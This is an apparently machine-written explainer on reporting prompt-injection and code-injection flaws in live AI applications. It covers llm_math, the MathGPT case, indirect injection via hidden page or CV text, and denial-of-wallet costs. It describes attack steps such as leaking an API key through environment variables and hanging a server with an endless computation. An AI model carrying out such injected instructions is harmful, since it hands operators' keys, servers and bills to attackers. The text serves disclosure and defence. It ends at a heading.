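# Reporting and fixing prompt-injection and code-injection flaws in live AI applications without running up the operator's bill

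## How an AI application comes to run an attacker's instructions, and who can fix it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. If the application only displays the model's answer, the damage may be limited to an odd answer. But some applications run the answer as a program. In those applications, prompt injection can lead to code injection, where the attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer.

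Many of these applications use a model that the operator, the person or company running the application, rents from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. With each request, the application sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the operator's account. The provider charges that account by the token, a piece of text about the size of a word or part of one, and the user usually pays nothing for the request.

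### The path of one request

The maths helper llm_math is an easy-to-follow example of how an AI application comes to run an attacker's instructions. It used to be part of LangChain, an open-source library of components for building on language models. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, published by the chip maker NVIDIA in 2023, explains the example step by step.

A user types a question, such as what the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers is. The helper pastes it into a prompt template, a fixed text with instructions for turning a maths problem into Python code. The helper sends the combined text to the paid model, which returns a few lines of Python. It then runs those lines in a Python interpreter and returns the result to the user. Such helpers often send the result through the model again to tidy the wording, so the operator can end up paying for two model calls per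 question.

The interpreter here is the sink, the component that acts on the model's output. In other applications, the sink may be a database that runs a query the model wrote, a web page that displays the model's answer as HTML, or a tool that fetches whatever address the model supplies.

Nothing in llm_math forced the model to stick to maths, as its template intended. NVIDIA's testers entered an instruction instead of a maths problem, the model returned the code they wanted, and the interpreter ran it. Their demonstration only listed the contents of a file, but they note that nearly any other Python program would have run as well. Untrusted text therefore reached the interpreter, though to the operator it seemed to stop at the template. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a web application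 with the same design and suggests that an attacker might use it to encrypt a connected database or read out its contents.

### Changing the words, or reaching a sink

The same trick does much less damage to an application with no sink worth attacking. In NVIDIA's other example, an attacker gets a shoe shop's chatbot to call the customer a silly goose. The attacker has "taken control" of the model in both cases, but the shoe shop's model isn't connected to anything else the attacker could control.

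This is why the severity of a reported flaw depends so heavily on the components that receive the model's output. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examined eight long-familiar web vulnerabilities and found that the weakness usually lies outside the model, in a database account with too many permissions or a page that displays HTML without cleaning it. The model carries the attacker's text there. The study left out the running of model-written code because it is not a traditional web vulnerability, but the maths helper fits the same pattern, because an interpreter with full access to the machine would be dangerous behind any component that passed on a stranger's text.

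Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models, still uses this design in its CSV Agent component, which has a model write Python to work on a table of data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a malicious script that got past a filter for forbidden code. The script then ran without a sandbox, which would have limited what it could access. The entry classifies the flaw as "Code Injection" and rates its severity 9.5 out of 10.

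In all these cases the attacker types into the application, which is called direct injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the application later reads for someone else. They found that text on a page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the person viewing the page could not see the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, which the recruiter's screening system treats as an instruction to approve the candidate. A maths helper that accepts only typed questions is open only to direct injection, but if it also reads worksheets from a link, anyone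 who can edit a worksheet can try to control the code the helper runs.

People use the term "prompt injection" differently, which can cause confusion in a report. Alt and colleagues use it for both kinds, while OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions placed in external content, which excludes attacks the user types.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

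Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because there are no separate channels inside the model. The model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.

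Providers train models on labels that mark which text comes from the operator, the user or an outside tool. The labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them, along with delimiters and written warnings, as good engineering practice that falls short of a hard boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internals to see why. They trained small classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the trace a label leaves in the model's internal state. When they then ran a conversation about gardening through a small open model, the classifiers' readings depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning were given an average probability of being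 reasoning of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when all the text was relabelled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least confusion of this kind and 70% where they detected the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a limit on what any fix inside the model can achieve. Suppose someone has to guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from the operator or from an outsider, with the odds equal at the start. The best possible guesser still errs with probability

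½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Only with no overlap at all does the error vanish. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since the word "write" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever typed it. Training cannot make up the difference with certainty, because a finite set of examples cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one request. From this they prove that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee that irrelevant changes of wording or encoding will never sway its decisions about tools and permissions.

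Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, the overlap deeper in the model, where context has changed the numbers. The failure rate can also be low without a guarantee. At a distance of 0.98, the best guesser is wrong once in a hundred times. The theorem also does not rule out a control outside the model, such as a separate program that decides whether a tool may run.

The measured success rate of prompt-injection attacks varies greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company has since superseded. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. OpenAI, which runs a browser agent exposed to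 the whole web, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can end up in a tool's arguments even when the model has followed no foreign instruction. For instance, the model could faithfully copy a customer's name that contains a database command, and the database could then run that command.

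### Who can change what

Four parties have a hand in a repair, and their powers differ a good deal.

The person who finds and reports the flaw can describe it, supply evidence and suggest a fix, but cannot change the running service.

Operators can change the most, because they write the template, choose the model and decide what the sink may do, including whether model-written code runs at all. NVIDIA advises treating everything the model produces as potentially malicious and giving each action no more privilege than the least trusted person whose text went into the prompt. Operators also pay for every model call, whether it comes from a customer, an attacker or a well-meaning tester.

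Rewriting the prompt is the operator's cheapest option and the least dependable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a mock ticket site whose assistant could fetch web addresses, and attacked it ten times per scenario with each of seven models. A stricter prompt with a list of permitted addresses stopped every direct attack. When the instruction was hidden in a customer review, the stricter prompt reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss 120B from five in ten to none, but successful attacks on Llama 3.3 70B rose from six to ten. The rise is hard to interpret, since the researchers had reworded the hidden instruction to get around the stricter prompt and made only ten attempts, but a prompt that failed in all ten is a poor security boundary.

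The framework maker writes shared code, such as LangChain or Flowise, that many operators install. One repair can protect all of them, but only after each has updated. LangChain fixed the particular llm_math exploit in version 0.0.141 and later removed the risky components from its core library, but anyone could still import them from older versions. A repair can also be inadequate. *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) was published in June by the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for handling vulnerability reports. In September the programme published another advisory on the same piece of code, with a different fix. The framework maker pays nothing when someone attacks or tests an operator's installation.

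The model provider can train models to resist injection and look for new attacks before others find them. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes using automated attacks on its own agent to find weaknesses and then shipping mitigations. The choice of model matters too. On the ticket site without the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made none of the forbidden requests in the direct attacks, while Llama 3.3 70B made all of them. But the site had the same vulnerability in every run, and a provider cannot restrict an interpreter on the operator's server. The provider also charges for hostile calls as it does for any others.

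Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does by operating ChatGPT and providing its model. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the security firm Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to limit data theft. The flaw was in how the application previewed web pages. OpenAI fixed it on its own servers, so users didn't have to install an update.

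### Reporting a flaw, and the cost of showing it

Coordinated disclosure means privately reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records this process for the later Flowise flaw, with a report to the vendor on 23 April and a coordinated advisory on 9 September. By contrast, someone posted the llm_math flaw publicly on LangChain's GitHub page on 30 January 2023. Two more reports followed in February, and NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw had not been mitigated promptly.

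A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability, which lets people track it across products and advisories. In September 2026 the maker of OpenCode, an AI coding tool, patched a critical flaw without a CVE, and the researchers who had reported the flaw warned that automated scanners would therefore not flag the vulnerable versions (*Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

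Many organisations publish a disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and what they can expect in return. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. Safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action over research that follows the policy.

These customs work most easily for software that researchers can download and test themselves. NVIDIA's testers could run llm_math on their own machine with their own API key. An outsider who suspects the same flaw in a live maths site has no copy of its template or server code, and the obvious way to show the flaw is to exploit it. Each attempt sends at least one call to the model at the operator's expense and, if it works, runs the tester's code on the operator's machine. Because an attack may succeed less than one time in five, a single failure doesn't rule out the flaw,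 so a careful tester tries again and adds to the operator's bill.

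## The MathGPT case: a code-injection flaw, its repair and a request not to test it

In January 2023, an outsider faced this choice with a live maths site called MathGPT. It had the same design as llm_math, with OpenAI's GPT-3 writing the Python, and it showed users both the code and the result. José Manuel Nápoles Duarte built it with Streamlit, a toolkit for turning Python scripts into web pages, and hosted it on Streamlit's service. He chose this design because ChatGPT was bad at maths, according to the launch post on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products. With Python doing the calculating, MathGPT could handle matrices and college physics problems.

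The danger had been publicly known since at least September 2022, when Riley Goodside (2022) posted a prompt that got GPT-3 to do arithmetic using Python and warned people not to use it outside a security sandbox because it would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked".

MathGPT's operator also paid for every visitor's questions. A similar application, JavaFXpert's *gpt-math-techniques* (2022), required visitors to enter their own OpenAI key from 24 December 2022, according to its change log. Anyone who attacked it after that would have paid for the model calls themselves.

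The attack is dated 28 January, when MathGPT was getting a lot of attention. Streamlit featured it in a roundup for the week of 22 to 29 January (Streamlit, 2023) and made it app of the month in *Monthly rewind > January 2023* (2023).

### Nine steps, from background reading to a hung server

That date comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The catalogue lists the case as AML.CS0016, names Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp as the person who carried it out, and divides it into nine steps. Only some of the steps involved sending anything to MathGPT, and the rest are things Stumpp read, concluded or could have done.

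Stumpp began by reading about the kinds of prompt that make a model ignore its instructions. This reading cost the operator nothing. Stumpp then used MathGPT much as any visitor would, trying the examples it supplied and some other questions. The code it displayed led Stumpp to suspect that the application ran whatever GPT-3 wrote. A tester could hardly have skipped this step, and it cost the operator no more than ordinary use.

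In the third step, Stumpp wrote prompts by hand to test whether the model would follow an outsider's instructions and whether the application would run the code the model returned. In the fourth step, a harmless example confirmed both, as MathGPT produced Python that printed a greeting instead of solving a problem.

The fifth and sixth steps are conclusions from the greeting, and the entry lists no new input for either. One is that prompt injection gave an attacker a way into the application, and the other is that an attacker could run any program they could get the model to write.

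In the seventh step, Stumpp got the application to display its environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a running program, which included MathGPT's OpenAI API key. With the key, Stumpp could have used up the application's query budget at the operator's expense, which the entry lists as the eighth step. In the ninth, Stumpp got the model to write a computation that never ended. The application hung while running it, and eventually the host server restarted. The entry doesn't specify whether the restart was manual or automatic.

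The key leaked and the service went down. The summary at the top of the ATLAS entry is confusing about the outage, because it mentions a denial-of-service attack but then says the actor "could have" brought down the application. The description of the ninth step confirms the outage but doesn't give its length.

There is no sign that anyone spent the query budget, but it was a serious possibility because someone with the key can call the model directly and bypass any limits the application sets on its visitors. In a 2024 case in the same catalogue, criminals used stolen credentials to run models on other people's cloud accounts, and the security firm Sysdig estimated the worst-case cost for a single model at $46,000 a day. A small maths site's account may well have had a much lower limit, but the entry doesn't include a figure.

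### Whether the greeting was enough

A printed greeting is good evidence that injected code ran, but it isn't conclusive, because a language model can write a greeting without running Python. Goodside had to clear up a similar confusion in 2022, when a display bug made part of an answer look as if the model had not written it. With MathGPT there was little doubt, since the application showed users the code and the computed answer. A tester could have removed that doubt by asking for the checksum of a made-up phrase, a long string that Python computes instantly and GPT-3 had no realistic chance of guessing. This would have cost about as much as the greeting and exposed nothing private.

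The better argument for going further is that a greeting doesn't show what the code can reach. An interpreter in a well-built sandbox with no secrets and a short time limit would print the same greeting, and the flaw would be nearly harmless. Finding the key ruled that out. It also gave the operator evidence that was hard to dismiss, which matters because reports about language models are easy to doubt. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report to OpenAI about ChatGPT leaking other users' data, describes how hard it is to tell a real leak from text the model has invented. OpenAI's bug bounty paid $2,000 for that report, but only after someone had reopened it.

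This argument is flawed because the operator could have found out, without Stumpp's help, what the interpreter could reach. The operator knew where the key was. Even an outsider could have made a good guess, since *Secrets management*, a page in Streamlit's public documentation, explains that a secret stored at the top level of an application's settings is also readable as an environment variable. Streamlit had also explained this when it introduced the feature. The ATLAS entry doesn't explain how MathGPT's key got where Stumpp found it, but this is a likely route. A report containing the greeting and a link to that page would have been nearly as convincing, without exposing the key to a stranger.

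If the operator had doubted such a report, Stumpp could have displayed the variables' names without their values. Printing the key also added less proof than it might seem to. The operator can compare it with the real one at a glance, but an outsider can verify a key only by using it, at the operator's expense.

The operator also didn't need to know that Stumpp had read the key to see that it needed replacing. MathGPT was open to the public, and anyone who had found the flaw earlier could have read the key without telling anyone. The greeting alone was reason enough to treat the key as compromised. Reading the key made the report more persuasive but wasn't necessary to prove the flaw or decide on the repair.

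The endless computation is much harder to defend. Once Stumpp could run arbitrary Python, the only open question was whether anything would stop a program that ran too long. Stumpp could have largely answered it by running a program that paused for half a minute, or by asking the operator. Instead, the application stopped responding in the same week that Streamlit was sending people to it, and Stumpp could not know how soon it would recover.

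The makers may have agreed to all of this in advance, but nothing in the entry suggests it. ATLAS classifies the case as an "exercise" rather than an "incident", but that doesn't show whether they agreed, because the catalogue uses "exercise" both for Microsoft's tests of its own Azure service and for outside researchers' attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In fairness to Stumpp, the term "prompt injection" was only a few months old, and Stumpp did report the flaw to people who could fix it.

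### One sentence about the repair

ATLAS covers the repair in a single sentence. Stumpp disclosed the attacks and their results to the MathGPT and Streamlit teams, who responded by "filtering on select prompts and rotating the API key".

Rotating the key, which means cancelling it and issuing a new one, made the key Stumpp had seen useless, along with any copies other people might have taken. Rotation did not stop people from running code in the interpreter to read its environment variables, so a new key stored there could leak in the same way.

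The filter was therefore the only recorded change that could keep an attacker from reaching the interpreter, and a filter on selected prompts stops only the wordings its author thought of. The entry doesn't list a sandbox, a time limit on computations or a safer place for the key, though the teams may have added all three without anyone recording it. The two recorded measures support only the conclusion that the attacks Stumpp reported probably stopped working as written.

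The entry also leaves out when Stumpp made the report, when the repair went in, which team did what, and whether OpenAI's usage records showed anyone else using the old key. Most importantly, it doesn't mention anyone checking the fix. Stumpp had a list of prompts that had worked and could have retried them at the operator's request. Perhaps that happened, but the entry, which MITRE last modified in November 2025, contains no result of a retest.

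The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) published a second public record of the case, AVID-2023-V016, on 31 March 2023. The entry gives its class as "ATLAS Case Study" and repeats the ATLAS summary, including the sentence about the repair, so it is not independent confirmation. It is useful mainly for its date, which shows that the repair was on record about nine weeks after the attack.

Stumpp may have gone public well before that. On 3 February, Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quoted a post he credits to Ludwig Stumpp, whose author had just extracted the secret OpenAI key of "a very well known GPT-3 application". The post doesn't name the application, so the link to MathGPT is an inference, though the author's name, the method and the timing all fit. If it was MathGPT, Stumpp publicly explained the attack within a week but withheld the target's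 name. It isn't clear whether the operator had replaced the key by then.

Neither ATLAS nor AVID lists a CVE for the flaw, although similar flaws in software that people install have them. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) covers the LangChain maths helper, and OSV's *CVE-2024-10950* (2025) covers a code-running plugin in an application called gpt_academic. Both entries list the affected versions so that people who run the software can check their own copy, but MathGPT's users had no copy to check.

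Hosted applications still have security problems. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on model-sharing sites, used a tool called Insightor to look for risky code injection and leaks of sensitive data. The researchers released a list of the applications it flagged as potentially vulnerable.

### "Please do not attempt to hack it"

Many people probably know of the case from Learn Prompting, an online guide to writing prompts for language models. Its page on code injection mentions the attack and links to MITRE's report. It also includes a notice that MathGPT "has since been secured against code injection" and a request not to attack it because "they pay for API calls". Sander Schulhoff kept both the notice and the request in *Code Injection*, a copy of the page last updated on 25 March 2025, more than two years after the attack.

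The request is reasonable. A page that teaches an attack and names a real target is likely to lead some readers to try it, and Schulhoff's biography on the page credits the guide with teaching three million people. If one in a thousand of them made a single attempt on MathGPT, the operator would pay for 3,000 hostile requests and learn nothing new from them. Any reader who repeated the endless computation could also take the site down for everyone else if the filter let it through.

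The page also gives readers a simplified maths app with a one-line template to attack instead of MathGPT. This app can't show whether MathGPT's repair works, because it has neither MathGPT's filter nor its server. According to the page, the app writes Python, but there is no mention of it running the code, so readers may be able to practise only the first half of the attack.

The claim that MathGPT is secure has much less support than the request not to test it. ATLAS says that the teams "took steps to mitigate" the flaw, which is much weaker than "secured". Learn Prompting gives no source for "secured" and no date or description of the repair. Schulhoff may have heard from the makers directly, but the page doesn't say so.

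An outsider can test the filter directly only by attacking the live site, which the operator has asked people not to do. Readers who respect that request can't find out whether the filter works, and those who ignore it are the least likely to report what they learn. The operator could easily have fixed this by publishing a few lines on what had changed, when, and who had retried the old attacks. Readers would still have had to take the operator's word for it, but they would have had specific claims to judge.

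Doubt about the repair doesn't weaken the request not to test the site. If the site was still vulnerable, many curious readers testing it would have done more harm than if the repair had worked, because some would have reached the interpreter and perhaps the new key. A reader can follow the request to keep the operator's bill down without believing that MathGPT is safe.

It isn't clear whether the original MathGPT is still running, and so whether its operator still has a bill to protect. ATLAS and AVID both give its original address on Streamlit's hosting service, but a link in a database doesn't show that the application works. The present tense in Learn Prompting's notice is also weak evidence, since old warnings often stay on a page after the application they protect has gone. A college tutoring service also called MathGPT now advertises *AI-Powered Tutoring & Teaching that Students Love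 and Instructors Trust*, but it appears to have no connection with Nápoles Duarte's application. Even if the original site still works, its code and model may have changed since 2023, so a failed attack today would not show that the filter worked then.

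## What a test costs the operator

The bill for testing an application like MathGPT depends on how many times the tester tries and how much work the application does each time:

cost = trials × model calls per trial × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool and hosting charges

A trial is one complete attempt, from sending the test input to seeing what the application does with it. Input tokens are everything the application sends to the model, including the operator's own template, and output tokens are everything the model writes. An output token costs five times as much as an input token for the current models in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, the companies' price lists as of late November 2026.

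### A chatbot and an agent

A test question to a chatbot might trigger one model call, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the question costs 0.2 cents for input and 0.5 cents for output, or 0.7 cents in total. With Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, the same question costs 2.8 cents, which is still too little for an operator to notice.

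The 500 output tokens must include any reasoning the model does before it answers. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning", so a one-line answer can cost far more than the line itself. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning added, the 0.7-cent question would cost 5.7 cents.

An agent costs more because the model works in steps. It chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again, and each call usually resends the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first call sends 2,000 tokens and every later call sends 500 more than the one before. The total input after k calls is then

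2,000k + 500 × k(k − 1)/2

For 24 calls, that comes to 186,000 input tokens. If the model also writes 400 tokens per call, one trial costs 47 cents at the $2 and $10 prices, or 67 times as much as the chatbot question. At $8 and $40, it costs $1.87. These token counts are made up, but they are close to the averages in *GABench* (2026), where agents answering open-ended questions about graphs used about 186,000 input tokens and 12,000 to 13,000 output tokens.

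Caching can reduce this cost because providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and each call an agent makes mostly repeats earlier text. With Sonnet 5.5, the 47-cent trial would cost about 15 cents if every call could reuse everything the previous one sent.

Some agents do far more work than this. Each research campaign in *AlphaLab* (2026) made about 2,500 to 4,200 model calls and cost roughly $120 to $200. A tester who had to run a full campaign five times would cost the operator about $600 to $1,000.

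The cost is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models, most of them from 2025, attempted 500 software repairs four times each. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, but the gap could be as large as thirtyfold. When asked to predict their own token use, the models consistently underestimated it. A tester who can't see the operator's logs has even less information for estimating the cost.

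Tool charges may exceed token charges. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs 1 cent, more than the whole 0.7-cent question. OpenAI's smallest hosted container for running code costs 3 cents per 20-minute session. If a maths helper opened a new container for each question, containers would be its largest expense. Anthropic gives each customer 1,550 free hours of code execution a month.

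### Why testers have to repeat themselves

Models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this effect on a very small open model, which had to summarise a text containing a planted instruction to use a tool. The most effective type of attack succeeded in about half of single attempts. From this the researchers estimated an 86% chance of at least one success in three attempts and 99.6% in ten. The chance was lower, at 93.6%, when the same prompt was sent ten times, presumably because some wordings hardly ever work.

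After testing agent hijacking, the US standards agency NIST recommended measuring attack success over multiple attempts. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

One success shows that a flaw exists, but not that the attack is reliable. Suppose a tester's first five attempts all succeed. An attack with a true success rate of one half would do this with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, which is not the same as the probability that the true rate is one half. The tester can reasonably claim that the attack works more than half the time, which is useful because OpenAI requires some reported attacks to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

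The tester also has to decide on five attempts beforehand and report all of them. Someone who keeps trying until five attempts in a row succeed will eventually manage it even with an attack that works only half the time, after 62 attempts on average.

Showing that a repair works takes many more trials. If an attack still succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the same reasoning to public safety tests and found that even the largest it reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, could not support a claim that the rate was below 0.1%.

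A small test in which every attack fails is weak evidence that a defence works. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's stricter prompt stopped all ten hidden attacks on GPT-oss 120B, the result was still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 26%. A reported rate of 0% without the number of trials is even weaker evidence, because readers can't calculate an upper bound from it. Stated numbers can also mislead, because developers count trials differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some count tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, while others count single attempts.

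The table shows the cost of running five trials, which is enough for a convincing report, and 300 trials, which is enough for a modest claim about a fix. It leaves out caching, tools and hosting.

| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Chatbot, 5 trials | Chatbot, 300 trials | Agent, 5 trials | Agent, 300 trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.10 / $0.50 (Claude Haiku 5.5) | under $0.01 | $0.11 | $0.12 | $7.02 |
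| $2 / $10 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol) | $0.04 | $2.10 | $2.34 | $140.40 |
| $8 / $40 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | $0.14 | $8.40 | $9.36 | $561.60 |

Even the long test costs less than a typical lunch for a single-call chatbot. For an agent on an expensive model, the short test is still cheap, but the long one costs enough that a hobbyist would notice, and no outsider should run it without asking the operator. The tester needs all 300 trials only if the repair holds. If the attack still works one time in ten, the first success will take about ten trials on average, and the tester can stop there.

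Those 300 trials put an upper limit on the success rate only for the inputs the tester sent, and an attacker can try others. The tester must also be able to recognise a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence that explains the rule of three, tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they trust a count of zero. Similarly, a tester who reads only the chatbot's visible reply could miss that the injected instruction had called a tool. A 1% success rate gives an attacker who makes 300 attempts a 95% chance of getting through at least once, with the operator paying for all 300.

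### Requests that cost far more than usual

The probes described so far each cost about as much as a normal request, but some inputs make the application do far more work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's limits as 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens per call. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a call that reached both limits would cost $15.62, nearly 450 times as much as the chatbot question on the same model. Unless the application sets a lower limit, an attacker might reach the output limit alone with a short request for an enormous answer, which would cost the operator $6.40.

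Google's Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one answer. Gemini 4 Argon has cost $20 per million output tokens since 1 December, so a single answer can cost $20. Since 13 November, Google Cloud has also charged for answers longer than 32,000 tokens when the request times out, so the operator can pay for an answer that no user receives.

Loops are expensive because an agent resends its conversation at every step. If an injected instruction kept the 24-call agent going for 240 calls, the trial would cost about $31 instead of 47 cents, or about 65 times as much, although ideal caching would keep the total below $3. An attacker may not need to ask for a loop, because an impossible request could cost more than a difficult one. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on repairs that every model failed than on those that every model completed, and suggest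 that agents are bad at recognising when a task is hopeless. The endless computation that hung MathGPT, by contrast, used server time but no further tokens, because it ran in Python after the model had finished writing.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this kind of weakness "unbounded consumption". It is tenth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten risks for applications built on language models, and covers applications that let users make excessive, uncontrolled use of a model. The previous edition had a narrower entry about denial of service. The newer one also includes "denial of wallet", where the service may stay up but the operator can't afford to keep running it. The category gives testers a recognised name for a flaw that exposes no data and runs no hostile code. They can usually report it without running a full-scale attack, because one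 moderately long answer shows that the limit is missing, and they can calculate from it what a larger attack would cost.

An attack or a careless test can also shut out paying users while the bill is still small. Providers limit how much each account can use in a given period, and the whole application typically shares that allowance. Three hundred chatbot trials sent at once might cost only $2.10 but use up that minute's allowance, and customers would then get errors. Spreading the trials out avoids this at no extra cost.

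Small costs multiply when a test is published and readers repeat it. For example, three thousand attempts by Learn Prompting's readers would cost the operator $21 on the mid-priced chatbot but about $1,400 on the agent.

### What a stolen key can cost

A key like the one MathGPT exposed is worth money to thieves. In the 2024 case behind the $46,000-a-day estimate, Sysdig found that the attackers got in through a vulnerable web framework and were apparently planning to sell access to the victim's models. Their script checked credentials against ten AI services by sending deliberately invalid requests. The error messages showed whether an account had access without running a query, so the owner would have seen no unusual model charges at that stage.

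Sysdig's estimate assumes that the thief uses Claude 2 up to the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four cloud regions all day, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

By September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) had raised the estimate of the potential loss to over $100,000 a day as newer models appeared. Both estimates are now old. The same 2.88 billion tokens a day, split evenly between input and output, would cost about $69,000 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or about $17,000 at $2 and $10. A lower quota or a spending limit would reduce the loss.

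### Who gets the bill

When an application is free to its users, the operator normally pays the whole bill, but a small operator may be using a free allowance from the provider. Google, for example, offers one of its Flash models on both a free and a paid tier. Testing an application that runs on the free tier costs the operator no money, but it may use up an allowance that real users need.

Testing through a subscription can still cost the operator money, even if the tester feels they have already paid for it. The operator usually pays the provider by the token, while the subscriber pays a flat fee. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees work for chat, where typical usage is predictable, but work badly for agents. At 47 cents a trial, 43 trials would use up a $20 monthly fee. Some subscriptions, such as Anthropic's Team plan, limit usage, but the operator may lose money before a tester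 reaches the limit.

A bring-your-own-key arrangement, like the one in JavaFXpert's maths application, removes most of the operator's cost of testing, though the operator still pays for the server and still suffers if injected code damages it. The application also now handles visitors' keys. A code-injection flaw could expose those keys, and the visitors would then pay for whatever the thief ran. With indirect injection, a visitor may pay even if no key is stolen, because an attacker's hidden text in a document can trigger many calls on the key of whoever opens it.

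## Who may test a live AI service, and when it is right to

The operator usually pays for a test and controls the server it runs on, so a tester should have the operator's permission before sending anything. Some operators give permission in advance in a disclosure policy, but otherwise the tester has to ask.

### What a policy permits

Laws against hacking mostly punish access without authorisation. A disclosure policy protects testers by authorising certain tests in advance. The code-hosting company GitHub does this in its bug bounty terms, which treat research that follows the policy as "authorized" under US hacking and copyright law. GitHub also promises not to take legal action over accidental breaches of the policy made in good faith.

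IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) permits testing but forbids testers to impair access (for example, through denial-of-service tests), copy data out of its systems or trick its staff. Testers may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm a flaw. Once they have confirmed it, or come across sensitive data, they must stop and tell IBM. Anthropic similarly limits testers to what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

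Rules like these suit ordinary websites, where excess traffic matters mainly because it slows the service for other users, but they suit paid models less well. A tester could run the mid-priced 24-call agent 300 times over a week, slow nobody down and still add $140 to the operator's bill. IBM's policy doesn't mention model charges, though it does require testers to avoid harm to IBM, individuals and the public. An operator could settle this with one line stating how many requests a tester may send without asking first.

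If a policy doesn't mention a particular kind of test, the tester shouldn't take that as permission. IBM tells testers to get in touch before they try anything its policy doesn't mention. An operator with no policy has made testers no promises. An operator who puts a chatbot on the public web invites people to type questions into it, probably including some very odd ones, but hardly invites them to run their own programs on the server. A tester who asks for permission and gets no reply still doesn't have it.

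### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

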